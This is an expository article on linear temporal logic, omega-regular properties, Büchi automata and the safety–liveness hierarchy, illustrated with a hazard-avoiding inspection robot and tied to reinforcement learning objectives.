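# Linear temporal logic and omega-regular objectives as specifications for safety-critical systems

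## Systems that run without end and how their required behaviour is written down

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what a system must do over time. It combines yes-or-no statements about a single moment, such as "the valve is open", with words like "always" and "eventually", so that an engineer can write a requirement on a system's whole behaviour as a short formula with one exact meaning. Omega-regular properties are a somewhat wider class of requirements that includes everything LTL can express. Each of them has a corresponding finite automaton, a machine with finitely many internal states, that reads an endless input and accepts or rejects it. Computer scientists developed both ideas to reason about circuits and programs that have no natural end. More recently, researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, have used them to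 set the learner's goal.

### Reactive systems

Some programs, such as one that sorts a list, are meant to produce a result and stop. Such a program is correct if its output is right for every input. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, complained that the classical work on program correctness dealt only with programs like this and left out operating systems and real-time programs, "for which halting is rather an abnormal situation".

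Systems that run without end are usually called reactive systems. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) defines a reactive system as one whose main role is to maintain an ongoing interaction with its environment, rather than to produce a final result. Its examples include operating systems, embedded systems and the programs that control industrial plants. It also includes the parts of any concurrent program, even one that eventually stops, because each part has to interact with the others for as long as it runs. Communication protocols and mobile robots are also reactive systems.

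A reactive system is judged by its behaviour, meaning the sequence of states it passes through, because it has no final output to check. Pnueli's example is an operating system that must respond correctly to any incoming request. This requirement relates each request to a later response, and it must hold for every request. A system that responds to its first million requests but never responds to the next violates the requirement, even though each state may look correct on its own.

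The theory treats these behaviours as infinite. Real plants do eventually stop, but nobody can say in advance which step will be the last, and it would be odd for a requirement to depend on that. To include runs that stop, Manna and Pnueli extend a finished run by repeating its last state for ever. Baier and Katoen, in their standard textbook *Principles of Model Checking* (2008), similarly add a "stopped" state that leads only back to itself. They add that in a system of several interacting parts a dead end is usually a design error, which the engineer may prefer to find and repair first. In one of their examples, two traffic lights can change only in step with each other, and the designer has started both on red, so each waits for the other and neither ever changes.

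### States, labels and traces

For example, a robot might inspect an industrial plant that contains a hazard zone. When an alarm goes off, the robot drives to the site and inspects it, and a new alarm follows each inspection. On every trip it can take either a detour, which takes 4 steps and carries no risk, or a shortcut, which takes 2 steps but has a 1% chance of leading the robot into the hazard zone. In English, the requirement is that the robot must never enter the hazard zone and, after every alarm, must eventually inspect the site.

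Making this exact takes a few definitions. A state is a full description of the system at one moment, as far as the model goes. Time moves in separate steps, one state per step. An atomic proposition is a basic yes-or-no statement about the system at one moment, and the robot needs three:

- h: the robot is in the hazard zone
- a: an alarm is raised and still waiting
- s: the robot has reached the alarm site and inspected it

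The labelling function gives, for each state, the set of atomic propositions true in it. Seven states are enough to model the robot. One step covers both the arrival of an alarm and the first stretch of the drive towards it. In this model, a robot that strays into the hazard zone drives on and finishes its trip on time, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

| State | True propositions | What can come next |
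|---|---|---|
| Dock (start) | none | by the detour: its first leg; by the shortcut: the lane (99%) or the hazard zone (1%) |
| Detour, legs one to three | a | the next leg, and the site after leg three |
| Shortcut lane | a | the site |
| Hazard zone | a, h | the site |
| Alarm site | s | the same choice as at the dock |

A run is an infinite sequence of states. Its trace is what remains when one replaces each state by its label, so a trace is an infinite sequence of sets of true propositions. With ∅ for a step at which none of the three is true, a robot that always takes the detour produces this trace:

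∅ {a} {a} {a} {s} {a} {a} {a} {s} …

A robot that always takes the shortcut and strays on its second trip produces one that begins:

∅ {a} {s} {a, h} {s} {a} {s} …

Traces leave out the states because, according to Baier and Katoen, an observer sees only the atomic propositions. This also makes requirements easier to reuse. A requirement on traces mentions hazard zones, alarms and inspections, but not corridors or legs of a detour, so it carries over to a plant with a different floor plan once somebody supplies a labelling function for that plant. However, everything then depends on the labels. On a real robot, some sensor or classifier has to determine whether h is true, and if it gets this wrong, the trace is wrong too.

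By the standard definition, a specification is the set of acceptable traces. Manna and Pnueli illustrate it with a program that has one variable, x, and the property that x keeps increasing. A run in which x starts 0, 2, 3 and keeps rising is in the set, and a run that starts 0, 2, 1 is outside it, whatever comes later. Of the two robot traces above, the first is in the robot's set and the second is outside it because of its fourth step. If the robot breaks down on a safe stretch of its second trip, its trace ends in {a} {a} {a} forever, which is also outside the set because no inspection follows the second alarm. A trace is either in the set or outside it, so one entry into the hazard zone excludes a trace just as a hundred entries do.

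A system meets its specification if every trace it can produce lies in the set. Engineers usually define the set by listing separate properties, such as the two halves of the robot's requirement, and the specification is the set of traces that satisfy all of them. Manna and Pnueli see two advantages in such a list. Its writer doesn't need to work out how the properties interact, and so is less tempted to start designing the system. The list is also easy to change, because an engineer can add a third property, such as the robot always returning to its charger again, without touching the other two.

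### Chance, policies and two ways to score a run

When a system's behaviour involves chance, a requirement on "every trace it can produce" is a coarse test, because a robot with a one-in-a-billion fault fails it along with a robot that crashes daily. The usual model for systems that combine choice with chance is the Markov decision process (MDP). *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) defines an MDP as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting state, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next state from the current state and action alone. The table above describes an MDP in which the robot chooses between a detour and a shortcut at the dock and at the alarm site, and drives on everywhere else.

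A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may use chance, memory or both. "Take the shortcut for the first ten trips and the detour ever after" requires memory, because the robot starts its tenth and eleventh trips from the alarm site in the same state and can tell them apart only by counting past trips. Yang and colleagues allow memory because the best policy for an LTL requirement needs it in general, while the best policy for the more familiar discounted rewards, defined below, does not.

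Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains, and every set of runs that matters here has a definite probability. The satisfaction probability of a policy is the probability that its run has a trace in the specification. For the robot the sums are short, because in this model every route ends at the alarm site and the second half of the requirement takes care of itself:

- Always the detour: the robot never risks the hazard zone, so the satisfaction probability is 1.
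- Ten shortcuts, then the detour: the robot has to be lucky ten times, which has probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90.
- Always the shortcut: the chance of a clean record is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, after a hundred trips and about 0.00004 after a thousand. Over an endless run it is 0.

The last value is correct even though there is a run in which the robot takes the shortcut forever and is lucky every time, and the trace of that run is acceptable. The run has probability zero because, with a 1% risk on each trip and no end to the trips, the bad outcome eventually occurs with probability 1.

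Reinforcement learning usually scores behaviour in another way, with a reward function: a rule that gives a number at each step, whose accumulated total the learner maximises. Over an endless run a plain total can grow without limit, so the common practice is to shrink later rewards with a discount factor γ, a number below 1 by which each later step's reward is multiplied once more. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the learner maximises the expected value of

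r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Suppose the robot earns 1 for each inspection and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. On the detour the first inspection comes at step 4 and counts for 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The tenth comes at step 40 and counts for about 0.015. Over the infinite run, the discounted rewards sum to about 1.91. On the shortcut, with an inspection every second step, they sum to about 4.26.

Yang and colleagues treat both kinds of objective as functions that assign a number to every infinite run, and the value of a policy is the expected value of that number. For a reward function, the number is the discounted sum of rewards. For a specification, it is 1 if the trace is acceptable and 0 if it isn't, so its expected value is the satisfaction probability. In the robot example, the two objectives rank the policies in opposite orders, because the shortcut more than doubles the reward but has satisfaction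 probability 0. This comparison is unfair to reward functions, since any sensible designer would add a penalty for entering the hazard zone, but the designer would then have to decide how large the penalty should be. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about whether people can be trusted to get such numbers right.

### Four uses of a specification

The same set of traces can serve as a specification at several stages of a system's life. An engineer can check a finished design against it by model checking, in which, as Baier and Katoen describe, an algorithm determines whether a model of the system has the required property. An engineer can also start from the specification and have software construct a controller or policy that meets it. A monitor can check the system against the specification while it operates. *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and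 Schallhart, uses three verdicts for this (true, false and inconclusive) because a monitor sees only the part of the run that has already happened. A developer can also use the specification to train a learner. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, by Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026), presents an automatic translation of specifications into rewards for tasks that continue without resets, such as industrial process control.

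### Büchi and Pnueli

The first two of these uses already appeared in 1962 in a paper on pure logic, Büchi's *On a Decision Method in Restricted Second Order Arithmetic*. The paper answered the logician Alfred Tarski's question of whether a mechanical procedure can decide the truth of every sentence in a certain limited arithmetic. Sentences in this arithmetic can refer to natural numbers, the step from one number to the next, and arbitrary sets of numbers. They cannot express doubling, and no such procedure exists if doubling is added.

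Sets of natural numbers can describe endless behaviour because each set is also an infinite sequence of yes-or-no answers to whether 0 is in the set, whether 1 is, and so on. Several sets together form an infinite sequence of combinations of answers, which is a trace. The robot's trace consists of three sets of step numbers, the steps at which h, a and s hold. Büchi showed that every formula of this arithmetic is equivalent to one that describes a finite automaton moving along the sequence and passing through certain of its states infinitely often. A finite search can determine whether such an automaton accepts any sequence, and this gives the decision procedure.

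Büchi pointed out that the method could determine whether a proposed circuit satisfies a stated condition. The paper closes with unsolved problems. One is to find a method that decides, from the condition alone, whether any automaton satisfies it, which is the step from checking a design to constructing one. Mukund recounts in *Finite-state Automata on Infinite Inputs* that the subject grew into a rich mathematical theory, and that interest in it revived when these automata proved fundamental to the automatic verification of finite-state systems.

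Pnueli came to the problem from programming, fifteen years after that paper, and borrowed from tense logic, a branch of logic that studies statements about past and future. One could already state requirements on programs with explicit time variables, as in "for every time t₁ at which a request arrives there is a later time t₂ at which the system grants it". Such a language can express time dependencies of any complexity, but Pnueli thought it more useful to restrict the language and see how much one needs. Pnueli concentrated on two patterns, invariance and eventuality. Invariance means that something holds at every step of every run. Eventuality means that whenever one thing happens, another follows sooner or later. The robot's requirement contains one of each. Pnueli deliberately left aside how soon the second event must follow, whether within ten milliseconds or ten seconds. The "eventually"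 in the robot's requirement likewise has no deadline, so a robot that answered each alarm after a year would still satisfy it.

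## Linear temporal logic: its operators and what common formulas mean

Pnueli's 1977 logic has two temporal operators, G ("always") for invariance and F ("eventually") for eventuality. Today's LTL also has X ("next") and U ("until"). Many authors write □ for G, ◇ for F and ○ for X.

### Grammar and semantics

Every LTL formula comes from the following grammar, in which p stands for any atomic proposition:

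φ ::= true | p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The other operators are abbreviations: φ ∨ ψ ("φ or ψ") stands for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), φ → ψ ("if φ then ψ") for ¬φ ∨ ψ, F φ for true U φ, and G φ for ¬F¬φ, which means that φ never fails.

A formula is true or false at a particular step of a particular trace. If the trace is σ₀σ₁σ₂…, where σᵢ is the set of atomic propositions true at step i, the rules are:

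- p holds at step i if p is in σᵢ.
- ¬φ holds at step i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds if both φ and ψ do.
- X φ holds at step i if φ holds at step i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at step i if ψ holds at some step j ≥ i and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j.
- F φ holds at step i if φ holds at some step j ≥ i.
- G φ holds at step i if φ holds at every step j ≥ i.

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at step 0. Since j can equal i, "eventually" and "always" both include the present step. Pnueli chose this explicitly, as a change to the tense logic the operators came from.

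Take the robot that answers its first alarm by the detour and then breaks down on a safe stretch of its second trip. Its trace is ∅ {a} {a} {a} {s} {a}^ω, where ^ω means that the last part repeats forever. The operators have these values on it:

| Formula | Step 0: ∅ | Step 1: {a} | Step 2: {a} | Step 3: {a} | Step 4: {s} | Step 5 onwards: {a} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X a | true | true | true | false | true | true |
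| F s | true | true | true | true | true | false |
| G a | false | false | false | false | false | true |
| a U s | false | true | true | true | true | false |

The alarm is waiting at steps 1 to 3, but G a is false at each of them because the alarm stops waiting at step 4. The formula a U s is true at step 4 because s already holds there. From step 5 on, the formula is false because the alarm waits forever and the inspection never comes.

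### The robot's requirement as a formula

The requirement that the robot never enter the hazard zone and eventually answer every alarm becomes

G¬h ∧ G(a → F s)

The robot that always takes the detour has the trace ∅ ({a} {a} {a} {s})^ω, which satisfies the formula. No set in the trace contains h, so G¬h holds. Wherever a is true, s follows within three steps, so F s is true and so is a → F s. Wherever a is false, a → F s is true automatically. So a → F s is true at every step, and G(a → F s) holds.

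The trace of the robot that breaks down violates the formula. G¬h still holds, but at step 5 in the table, a is true and F s is false, so a → F s fails there. This single failure makes G(a → F s) false at step 0.

A trace with no alarms satisfies the formula. One inspection can also answer any number of alarms; for example, the s at step 4 answers the a at steps 1, 2 and 3. If the plant has two alarm sites, the engineer needs separate propositions (a₁ and s₁, a₂ and s₂) and a separate response formula for each site. Otherwise, an inspection of one site will count as an answer to alarms at both.

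### Five common patterns

Most specifications use very little of the grammar. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification*, collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 511 of them (92%) fit one of eight patterns. "Every p leads to a later q" accounted for 245, "always p" for 119 and "never p" for 85. More than half of the specifications (304) came from the patterns' inventors, their collaborators or their students, but these three patterns were also the most common, in the same order, among the other 251.

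Known patterns are worth using because a requirement that is simple to state in English can need a complicated LTL formula. In one of Dwyer and colleagues' examples, a lift that has been called to a floor may arrive there at most twice before it opens its doors at that floor. Expressing this in LTL takes five nested untils.

The table below gives five patterns that cover most needs. It uses three new propositions: c for "the robot is at its charger", k for "the robot's estimate of its own position is accurate", and o for "an operator gives clearance". The operator W, "weak until", works like U but doesn't require the awaited event to happen, so φ W ψ is short for (φ U ψ) ∨ G φ.

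| Pattern | Formula | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | G p | p holds at every step | G¬h: the robot is never in the hazard zone |
| Response | G(p → F q) | every p has a q at the same step or later | G(a → F s): every alarm leads to an inspection |
| Recurrence | GF p | p holds infinitely often | GF c: the robot always returns to its charger again |
| Persistence | FG p | from some step on, p holds forever | FG k: the position estimate settles and stays accurate |
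| Precedence | ¬q W p | q does not happen before p | ¬s W o: no inspection before clearance |

Invariance covers more than hazard zones. Pnueli included the absence of deadlock, the absence of division by zero, and mutual exclusion (two programs are never in their critical sections at the same time). An invariant can also be conditional. *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions* (Etumi, Taylor and Farrell, 2025) formalised a rule that Astrobee, a free-flying robot on the International Space Station, must not be in a keep-out zone while moving. The rule is G(m → ¬z), where m means "moving" and z means "in the zone".

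They compare their formula, G(m → ¬z), with an older pattern, G(m → G¬z), which is the stricter of the two under the standard semantics. They call their own stricter because, they say, the older one allows the robot to be in the zone at the step when m is true. But G includes the present step, so the older formula forbids z at that step and at every later one. The trace {m} {z} ∅^ω, in which the robot moves, stops and is then in the zone, satisfies G(m → ¬z) and violates G(m → G¬z).

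Recurrence is the natural formula for patrols. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) derives 22 patterns from 245 requirements in the robotics literature. The patrol of three locations is given there as GF l₁ ∧ GF l₂ ∧ GF l₃. A robot that visits all three once and then alternates between l₁ and l₃ forever violates this formula, because the robot visits l₂ only once.

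Persistence suits a system that needs an unknown but finite time to settle. It is a poor choice for avoiding a hazard, because FG¬h allows the robot to enter the hazard zone any number of times, as long as it eventually stays out for good.

### Formulas that are easy to confuse

FG p implies GF p, but GF p does not imply FG p. For example, the detour trace ∅ ({a} {a} {a} {s})^ω satisfies GF s, because there is always another inspection to come, but violates FG s, because the robot never stays in the inspected state for good. GF p fails exactly when FG¬p holds, so "the robot does not keep returning to its charger" means that from some step on it is never at its charger again.

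Strong until (U) requires the awaited event to happen eventually, whereas weak until (W) does not. Suppose no alarm ever sounds, no operator gives clearance and the robot stays at the dock, so its trace is ∅^ω. This trace satisfies ¬s W o, because no inspection happens without clearance, but it violates ¬s U o, because clearance never comes. Etumi and colleagues chose weak until for the rule that a spacecraft which loses its connection keeps trying to reconnect until it succeeds. With strong until, the spacecraft would violate its specification whenever the connection stayed down for good, even if it never stopped trying to reconnect.

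Precedence formulas differ on whether clearance (o) and inspection (s) may happen at the same step. The formula ¬s W o allows this, while Dwyer and colleagues' standard formula, F s → (¬s U (o ∧ ¬s)), requires clearance to come strictly earlier. Both formulas constrain only the first inspection. If each inspection needs fresh clearance, the engineer has to add something like G(s → X(¬s W o)).

Two weaker formulas look similar to the response formula G(a → F s). The first, a → F s, drops the G and so only covers an alarm waiting at step 0. The robot starts at the dock with no alarm waiting, so every trace it can produce satisfies this formula. The second, F a → F s, means "if there is ever an alarm, there is ever an inspection", and doesn't require the inspection to come after an alarm. The trace of the robot that broke down, ∅ {a} {a} {a} {s} {a}^ω, satisfies F a → F s because of the single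 inspection at step 4, but violates G(a → F s) because an alarm waits forever afterwards.

A formula can also fail to enforce the intended order. In Menghi and colleagues' example, a robot must visit the kitchen and then the office. An expert might write F(kitchen ∧ F office), but a robot that goes to the office, then the kitchen, then the office again also satisfies this formula. They fix this by adding ¬office U kitchen, which requires the robot to stay out of the office until it reaches the kitchen.

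### Assumptions about the environment

No robot can answer every alarm if a door on the only route stays shut forever. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008), in *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, observe that no system can meet many specifications as first written, and that a common reason is a missing assumption about the environment. The usual remedy is an implication, with the assumptions on the left and the system's guarantees on the right. With d for "the door is open", the duty to answer alarms becomes

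GF d → G(a → F s)

An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. If a specification has the form "assumptions imply guarantees", it is therefore true whatever the system does once an assumption fails. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) criticises this form because it treats a system that still does its job as no better than one that doesn't. In the paper's example, software must handle arriving planes, assuming that fewer than 100 arrive at once. If 100 arrive, the software can stop serving planes altogether and still satisfy its specification. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) treats this as a basic limitation of such specifications, and proposes adding the newly observed behaviour to the assumptions and weakening the guarantees only where necessary.

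It therefore matters which guarantees the engineer puts behind the arrow. Compare these two formulas:

- GF d → (G¬h ∧ G(a → F s))
- G¬h ∧ (GF d → G(a → F s))

Suppose the door jams shut and the robot stays in the hazard zone forever, giving the trace ∅ {a, h}^ω. This trace satisfies the formula with G¬h in the consequent of the implication, because the assumption GF d is false. It violates the formula that requires G¬h unconditionally. The unconditional version is clearly better for a rule that the robot can keep whatever the door does.

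A system can also make an assumption false by its own actions. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, describe two robots in a maze of six cells. The first robot must visit two corners infinitely often, on the assumption that the other visits the remaining two infinitely often. Given this specification, the program slugs constructed a controller in which the first robot moves into one of the other robot's corners at the first chance and stays there forever. The other robot can no longer visit that corner, so the assumption is false and the formula is true, although the first robot has abandoned its task.

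The specification in this example is in GR(1), a restricted form in which assumptions and guarantees consist of initial conditions, G conditions on single steps, and GF conditions. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) explains that slugs applies a stricter implication than plain LTL does. The system must satisfy its G guarantees for as long as the environment satisfies its initial and G assumptions, even if the environment violates a GF assumption. A controller for the inspection robot would have to keep it out of the hazard zone even if the door jammed. The robot could still stop answering alarms, because answering them is a liveness property, which no finite stretch of behaviour can violate.

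### Fairness

Many assumptions about the environment concern a scheduler's choices. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) gives the example of a program with two threads. One thread sets y to 0, and the other keeps adding 1 to y as long as y is above 0. In one possible run, only the thread that adds ever gets a turn, so y never becomes 0. A fairness assumption excludes such runs. Pnueli had already made such an assumption in 1977 to prove that concurrent programs finish, requiring that no processor be delayed forever while it is able to take a step.

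There are two standard versions. For an action, let e mean that it is possible (the usual word is "enabled") and t that it is taken:

- Weak fairness, FG e → GF t: if from some step on the action is always possible, it is taken infinitely often.
- Strong fairness, GF e → GF t: if the action is possible infinitely often, it is taken infinitely often.

The trace ({e} ∅)^ω is weakly fair but not strongly fair. The action is possible at every other step but never taken, and weak fairness allows this because FG e is false. The robot would face this at a junction where gaps in the forklift traffic keep opening and closing. Strong fairness guarantees that it eventually crosses, but weak fairness does not.

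Van Glabbeek and Höfner find that using probability to rule out unfair runs is essentially the same as assuming strong fairness for every transition. For instance, a run in which the robot takes the shortcut forever and never strays into the hazard zone has probability zero. It also violates strong fairness, because straying is possible on every trip but never happens.

Fairness assumptions are easy to overuse. Van Glabbeek and Höfner warn that ordinary implementations tend not to be fair, and that a proof that depends on fairness guarantees nothing about a system that behaves unfairly. A forklift dispatcher that always gives the robot the lowest priority could keep it waiting at the junction all day, and a proof that assumes strong fairness would not apply to that plant.

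### Branching time, finite traces and real-valued signals

An LTL formula is evaluated on one trace at a time, so it cannot express what a system could have done instead. Computation tree logic (CTL), from Clarke and Emerson's *Design and synthesis of synchronization skeletons using branching time temporal logic* (1982), puts either A ("on all paths from here") or E ("on some path from here") in front of every temporal operator. The CTL formula AG EF dock means that the robot must always be able to get back to the dock, whether or not it ever goes. No LTL formula is equivalent. Suppose a robot starts in a corridor, where at each step it can either wait or drive to the dock. It satisfies AG EF dock. If it loses the ability to drive, its only remaining trace is waiting forever, which was already among its traces. It therefore still satisfies every LTL formula it satisfied before, but it no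 longer satisfies AG EF dock. To deal with the robot that blocks the other's corner, Majumdar and colleagues use a requirement of this type, that at every point the other robot must still be able to meet its assumption. LTL can also express properties that CTL cannot, such as FG p. An advantage of CTL is that it can be checked quickly. The algorithm in Clarke, Emerson and Sistla's *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* takes time proportional to the size of the formula and to the size of the system's state graph.

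De Giacomo and Vardi set out LTL on finite traces, or LTLf, in 2013. It keeps the grammar of LTL but evaluates formulas on runs that end. "Always" then means "until the end of the run", "eventually" means "before the run is over", and X φ is false at the last step because there is no next step. LTLf suits tasks with a natural finish, such as "inspect all four checkpoints and be at the dock when the shift ends". This can be written as F p₁ ∧ F p₂ ∧ F p₃ ∧ F p₄ ∧ F(dock ∧ ¬X true), where ¬X true is true only at the last step. Formulas can change meaning on finite traces. For example, GF p and FG p differ on infinite traces, but on finite ones both mean "p holds at the last step". This makes LTLf a poor fit for the inspection robot, whose alarms keep arriving indefinitely.

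Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, replaces yes-or-no propositions with comparisons on real-valued signals, such as a distance or a temperature, and attaches time limits to the operators. Plain LTL can count steps. For example, G(a → (s ∨ X s ∨ XX s ∨ XXX s)) requires an inspection within three steps of every alarm, and the detour robot satisfies it. But the formula grows with the deadline, and it sets a deadline in seconds only if every step takes the same time. Several experts whom Etumi and colleagues interviewed wanted a rule that lets a robot enter a keep-out zone for a short, tolerable time before it returns to safety, which plain LTL handles badly. If x is the distance to the hazard zone in metres, the STL formula G(x < 0.5 → F[0,2] x ≥ 0.5) lets the robot come closer than half a metre for at most two seconds at a time.

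## Omega-regular properties and why they fit behaviour without an end

Omega-regular properties, which include every property LTL can express, are defined using finite words, or finite sequences of labels. A set of finite words is regular if some finite automaton recognises it or, equivalently, if some regular expression describes it. If U and V are sets of finite words, U·V^ω contains every infinite word made of a word from U followed by an infinite sequence of words from V, which may differ from one another. An omega-regular property is a union of finitely many such sets, where every U and V is regular and no V contains the empty word.

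The robot's requirement, G¬h ∧ G(a → F s), has this form. Let C be the set of labels without h, S the labels in C that contain s, and Q the labels in C that don't contain a. With * for any finite number of repetitions, including none, the requirement is

(C*S)^ω ∪ C*S·Q^ω ∪ Q^ω

The set (C*S)^ω contains the traces with infinitely many inspections, so every alarm has an inspection at the same step or later. C*S·Q^ω contains the traces in which no alarm waits after some inspection, and Q^ω contains those in which no alarm ever waits.

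### Automata, logic and closure

A Büchi automaton is a finite automaton that accepts an infinite word if some run on that word visits accepting states infinitely often. Büchi automata recognise exactly the omega-regular properties. Because an automaton has finitely many states, an accepting run must visit at least one accepting state q infinitely often. Let U be the set of words that lead from the start to q, and V the set of non-empty words that lead from q back to q. The accepted word then lies in U·V^ω, and the union of these sets over all accepting states has the form given in the definition. Conversely, an automaton for U·V^ω reads a word from U, switches nondeterministically to reading words from V, and visits an accepting state each time it completes one.

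Büchi's 1962 theorem states that the omega-regular properties are also exactly those definable in an arithmetic of steps and sets of steps, now called monadic second-order logic.

Omega-regular properties are closed under union, intersection and complement. For union, this follows from the definition. For intersection, one runs the two automata side by side and accepts if the pair keeps passing an accepting state of one and then an accepting state of the other. Complement is harder because swapping accepting and non-accepting states doesn't work, since a nondeterministic automaton can have both an accepting and a rejecting run on the same word. Büchi proved that the complement is still omega-regular, though his original construction can make the automaton doubly exponentially larger. Engineers regularly use intersection to join separate requirements into one, and complement to turn a requirement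 into the set of its violations, which a model checker searches for.

A Büchi automaton accepts at least one trace exactly when some accepting state is reachable from the start and lies on a cycle. A search can check this in time proportional to the automaton's size. If u leads to such a state and v leads around the cycle, the automaton accepts uv^ω, so every non-empty omega-regular property contains a trace that ends in a repeating loop. Two different omega-regular properties therefore always disagree on some trace of this kind, because the traces on which they disagree also form an omega-regular property.

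### What LTL leaves out

Some omega-regular properties have no LTL formula. The standard example, from Wolper's *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983), is that p must hold at every even step (0, 2, 4 and so on) and may or may not hold at the odd ones. Wolper had in mind programs that must check some condition every n steps. On the robot, p could be a heartbeat signal that a watchdog circuit samples every second step.

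A two-state automaton can check that p holds at every even step by alternating between its states and testing p in only one of them. The LTL formula p ∧ G(p → X¬p) ∧ G(¬p → X p) does not express this property, because it also forces p to be false at the odd steps and so rejects the trace in which p always holds.

Wolper proved that no LTL formula expresses this requirement. Let σᵢ be the trace in which p holds for i steps, fails once and then holds forever. With steps counted from 0, p fails at step i, so σᵢ meets the requirement exactly when i is odd. But an LTL formula with n occurrences of X has the same truth value on σᵢ for every i greater than n, so it cannot distinguish odd i from even i. The proof is by induction on the formula. For example, Gφ holds on σᵢ exactly when φ holds on each of σᵢ, σᵢ₋₁, and so on down to σₙ₊₁, and Gφ holds on σₙ. By the induction hypothesis, φ has the same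 value on all of σᵢ to σₙ₊₁, so Gφ has the same value for every i greater than n. The bound depends on the number of X's because each X shifts the trace by one step.

*On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022) lists several exact descriptions of what LTL can express. One is first-order logic, whose formulas can refer to single steps and their order but not to sets of steps. Another is the class of counter-free automata. A deterministic automaton is counter-free if, whenever reading a word u several times in a row returns it to the state it started from, reading u once does so too. The heartbeat automaton is not counter-free, because reading {p} twice returns it to the same state but reading {p} once does not. "Counting" here means counting in cycles, such as odd and even.

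The gap in expressiveness seems to matter little in practice. Wolper points out that a formula can express the heartbeat requirement if it may introduce an auxiliary proposition q that is true at exactly the even steps, since G(q → p) then expresses the rest. An engineer can add q to the model as a clock bit and stay within LTL. Size may be a better reason than expressiveness to prefer automata, because Boker and colleagues' translation from a counter-free automaton to LTL can produce a formula of triply exponential length.

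### Safety and liveness

The robot's requirement combines a prohibition with a duty. Leslie Lamport described the two kinds informally in 1977: a safety property states that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property that some good thing eventually does. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact:

- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite prefix after which no continuation gives a trace in P.
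- P is a liveness property if every finite word has some continuation that gives a trace in P.

G¬h is a safety property because a trace that violates it does so permanently at its first h. G(a → F s) is a liveness property because any finite history can be followed by an endless series of inspections, which would answer every alarm. The continuation can be any sequence of labels, even one that this robot could never produce, so G(a → F s) remains a liveness property even if the robot has broken down and will not answer its alarm.

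The two kinds call for different proofs. Proving a safety property means showing that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. Proving a liveness property means finding a measure of the distance to the good event, such as the number of legs left on the detour, and showing that it keeps shrinking. The distinction also helps in checking a specification for missing requirements. Manna and Pnueli give the example of a specification that forbids two processes from being in their critical sections at once but does not require that each process eventually enters, so a program that never lets any process enter satisfies it. Similarly, a robot parked at its dock forever satisfies G¬h.

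Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ be the set of traces whose every finite prefix has some continuation in P. This is the smallest safety property that contains P. Let L contain every trace in P and every trace outside P̄. The traces in both P̄ and L are then exactly the traces in P. L is a liveness property because every finite word has a continuation in L. If the word has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. Otherwise, all its continuations lie outside P̄ and therefore in L.

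For the robot, a finite word has an acceptable continuation exactly when it contains no h, so P̄ is G¬h. The construction gives L as F h ∨ G(a → F s). The engineer's split into G¬h and G(a → F s) has the same intersection and is easier to read. The liveness part therefore isn't unique. Similarly, p U q splits into p W q and F q.

The theorem has limited significance, since Alpern and Schneider also prove that every property is the intersection of two liveness properties (given at least two possible states). The useful part is P̄. A finite run has irreversibly violated P exactly when it has violated P̄, so a monitor can detect only violations of P̄.

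### The hierarchy of Manna and Pnueli

Manna and Pnueli classify properties more finely, into six classes, by how many of a trace's prefixes have to pass a test on finite words, such as "no label so far contains h". Yang and colleagues add a "finitary" class for properties that the first H steps decide, for some fixed H. The table uses b for "the brakes are on", v for "the pressure vessel has vented", x for "the robot is outside the building" and n for "the coolant temperature is normal". As before, c stands for "the robot is at its charger" and d for "the door is open".

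| Class | Prefixes that must pass the test | Formula | Safety-critical requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finitary | The first H steps decide | b ∧ X b ∧ XX b | The brakes are on for the first three steps, while the sensors start |
| Safety | All | G¬h | The robot is never in the hazard zone |
| Guarantee | At least one | F v | The pressure vessel vents at some point during a shutdown |
| Obligation | Combinations of safety and guarantee | G¬h ∧ F x | In an evacuation, the robot gets out and is never in the hazard zone |
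| Recurrence | Infinitely many | G(a → F s) | Every alarm leads to an inspection |
| Persistence | All but finitely many | FG n | After some disturbances, the temperature stays normal for good |
| Reactivity | Combinations of recurrence and persistence | GF d → GF c | If the door keeps opening, the robot keeps returning to its charger |

The response formula G(a → F s) is a recurrence property because a trace satisfies it exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes meet the condition "every alarm so far has had its inspection". The robot's whole requirement is also a recurrence property, because the recurrence class contains every safety property and is closed under intersection.

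The finitary properties are those that are both safety and guarantee properties, and the obligation properties are those that are both recurrence and persistence properties. Reactivity covers every omega-regular property. Negation exchanges safety with guarantee and recurrence with persistence. A requirement's class affects what kind of automaton can recognise it and what assurances a learning algorithm can provide about it, as later sections discuss.

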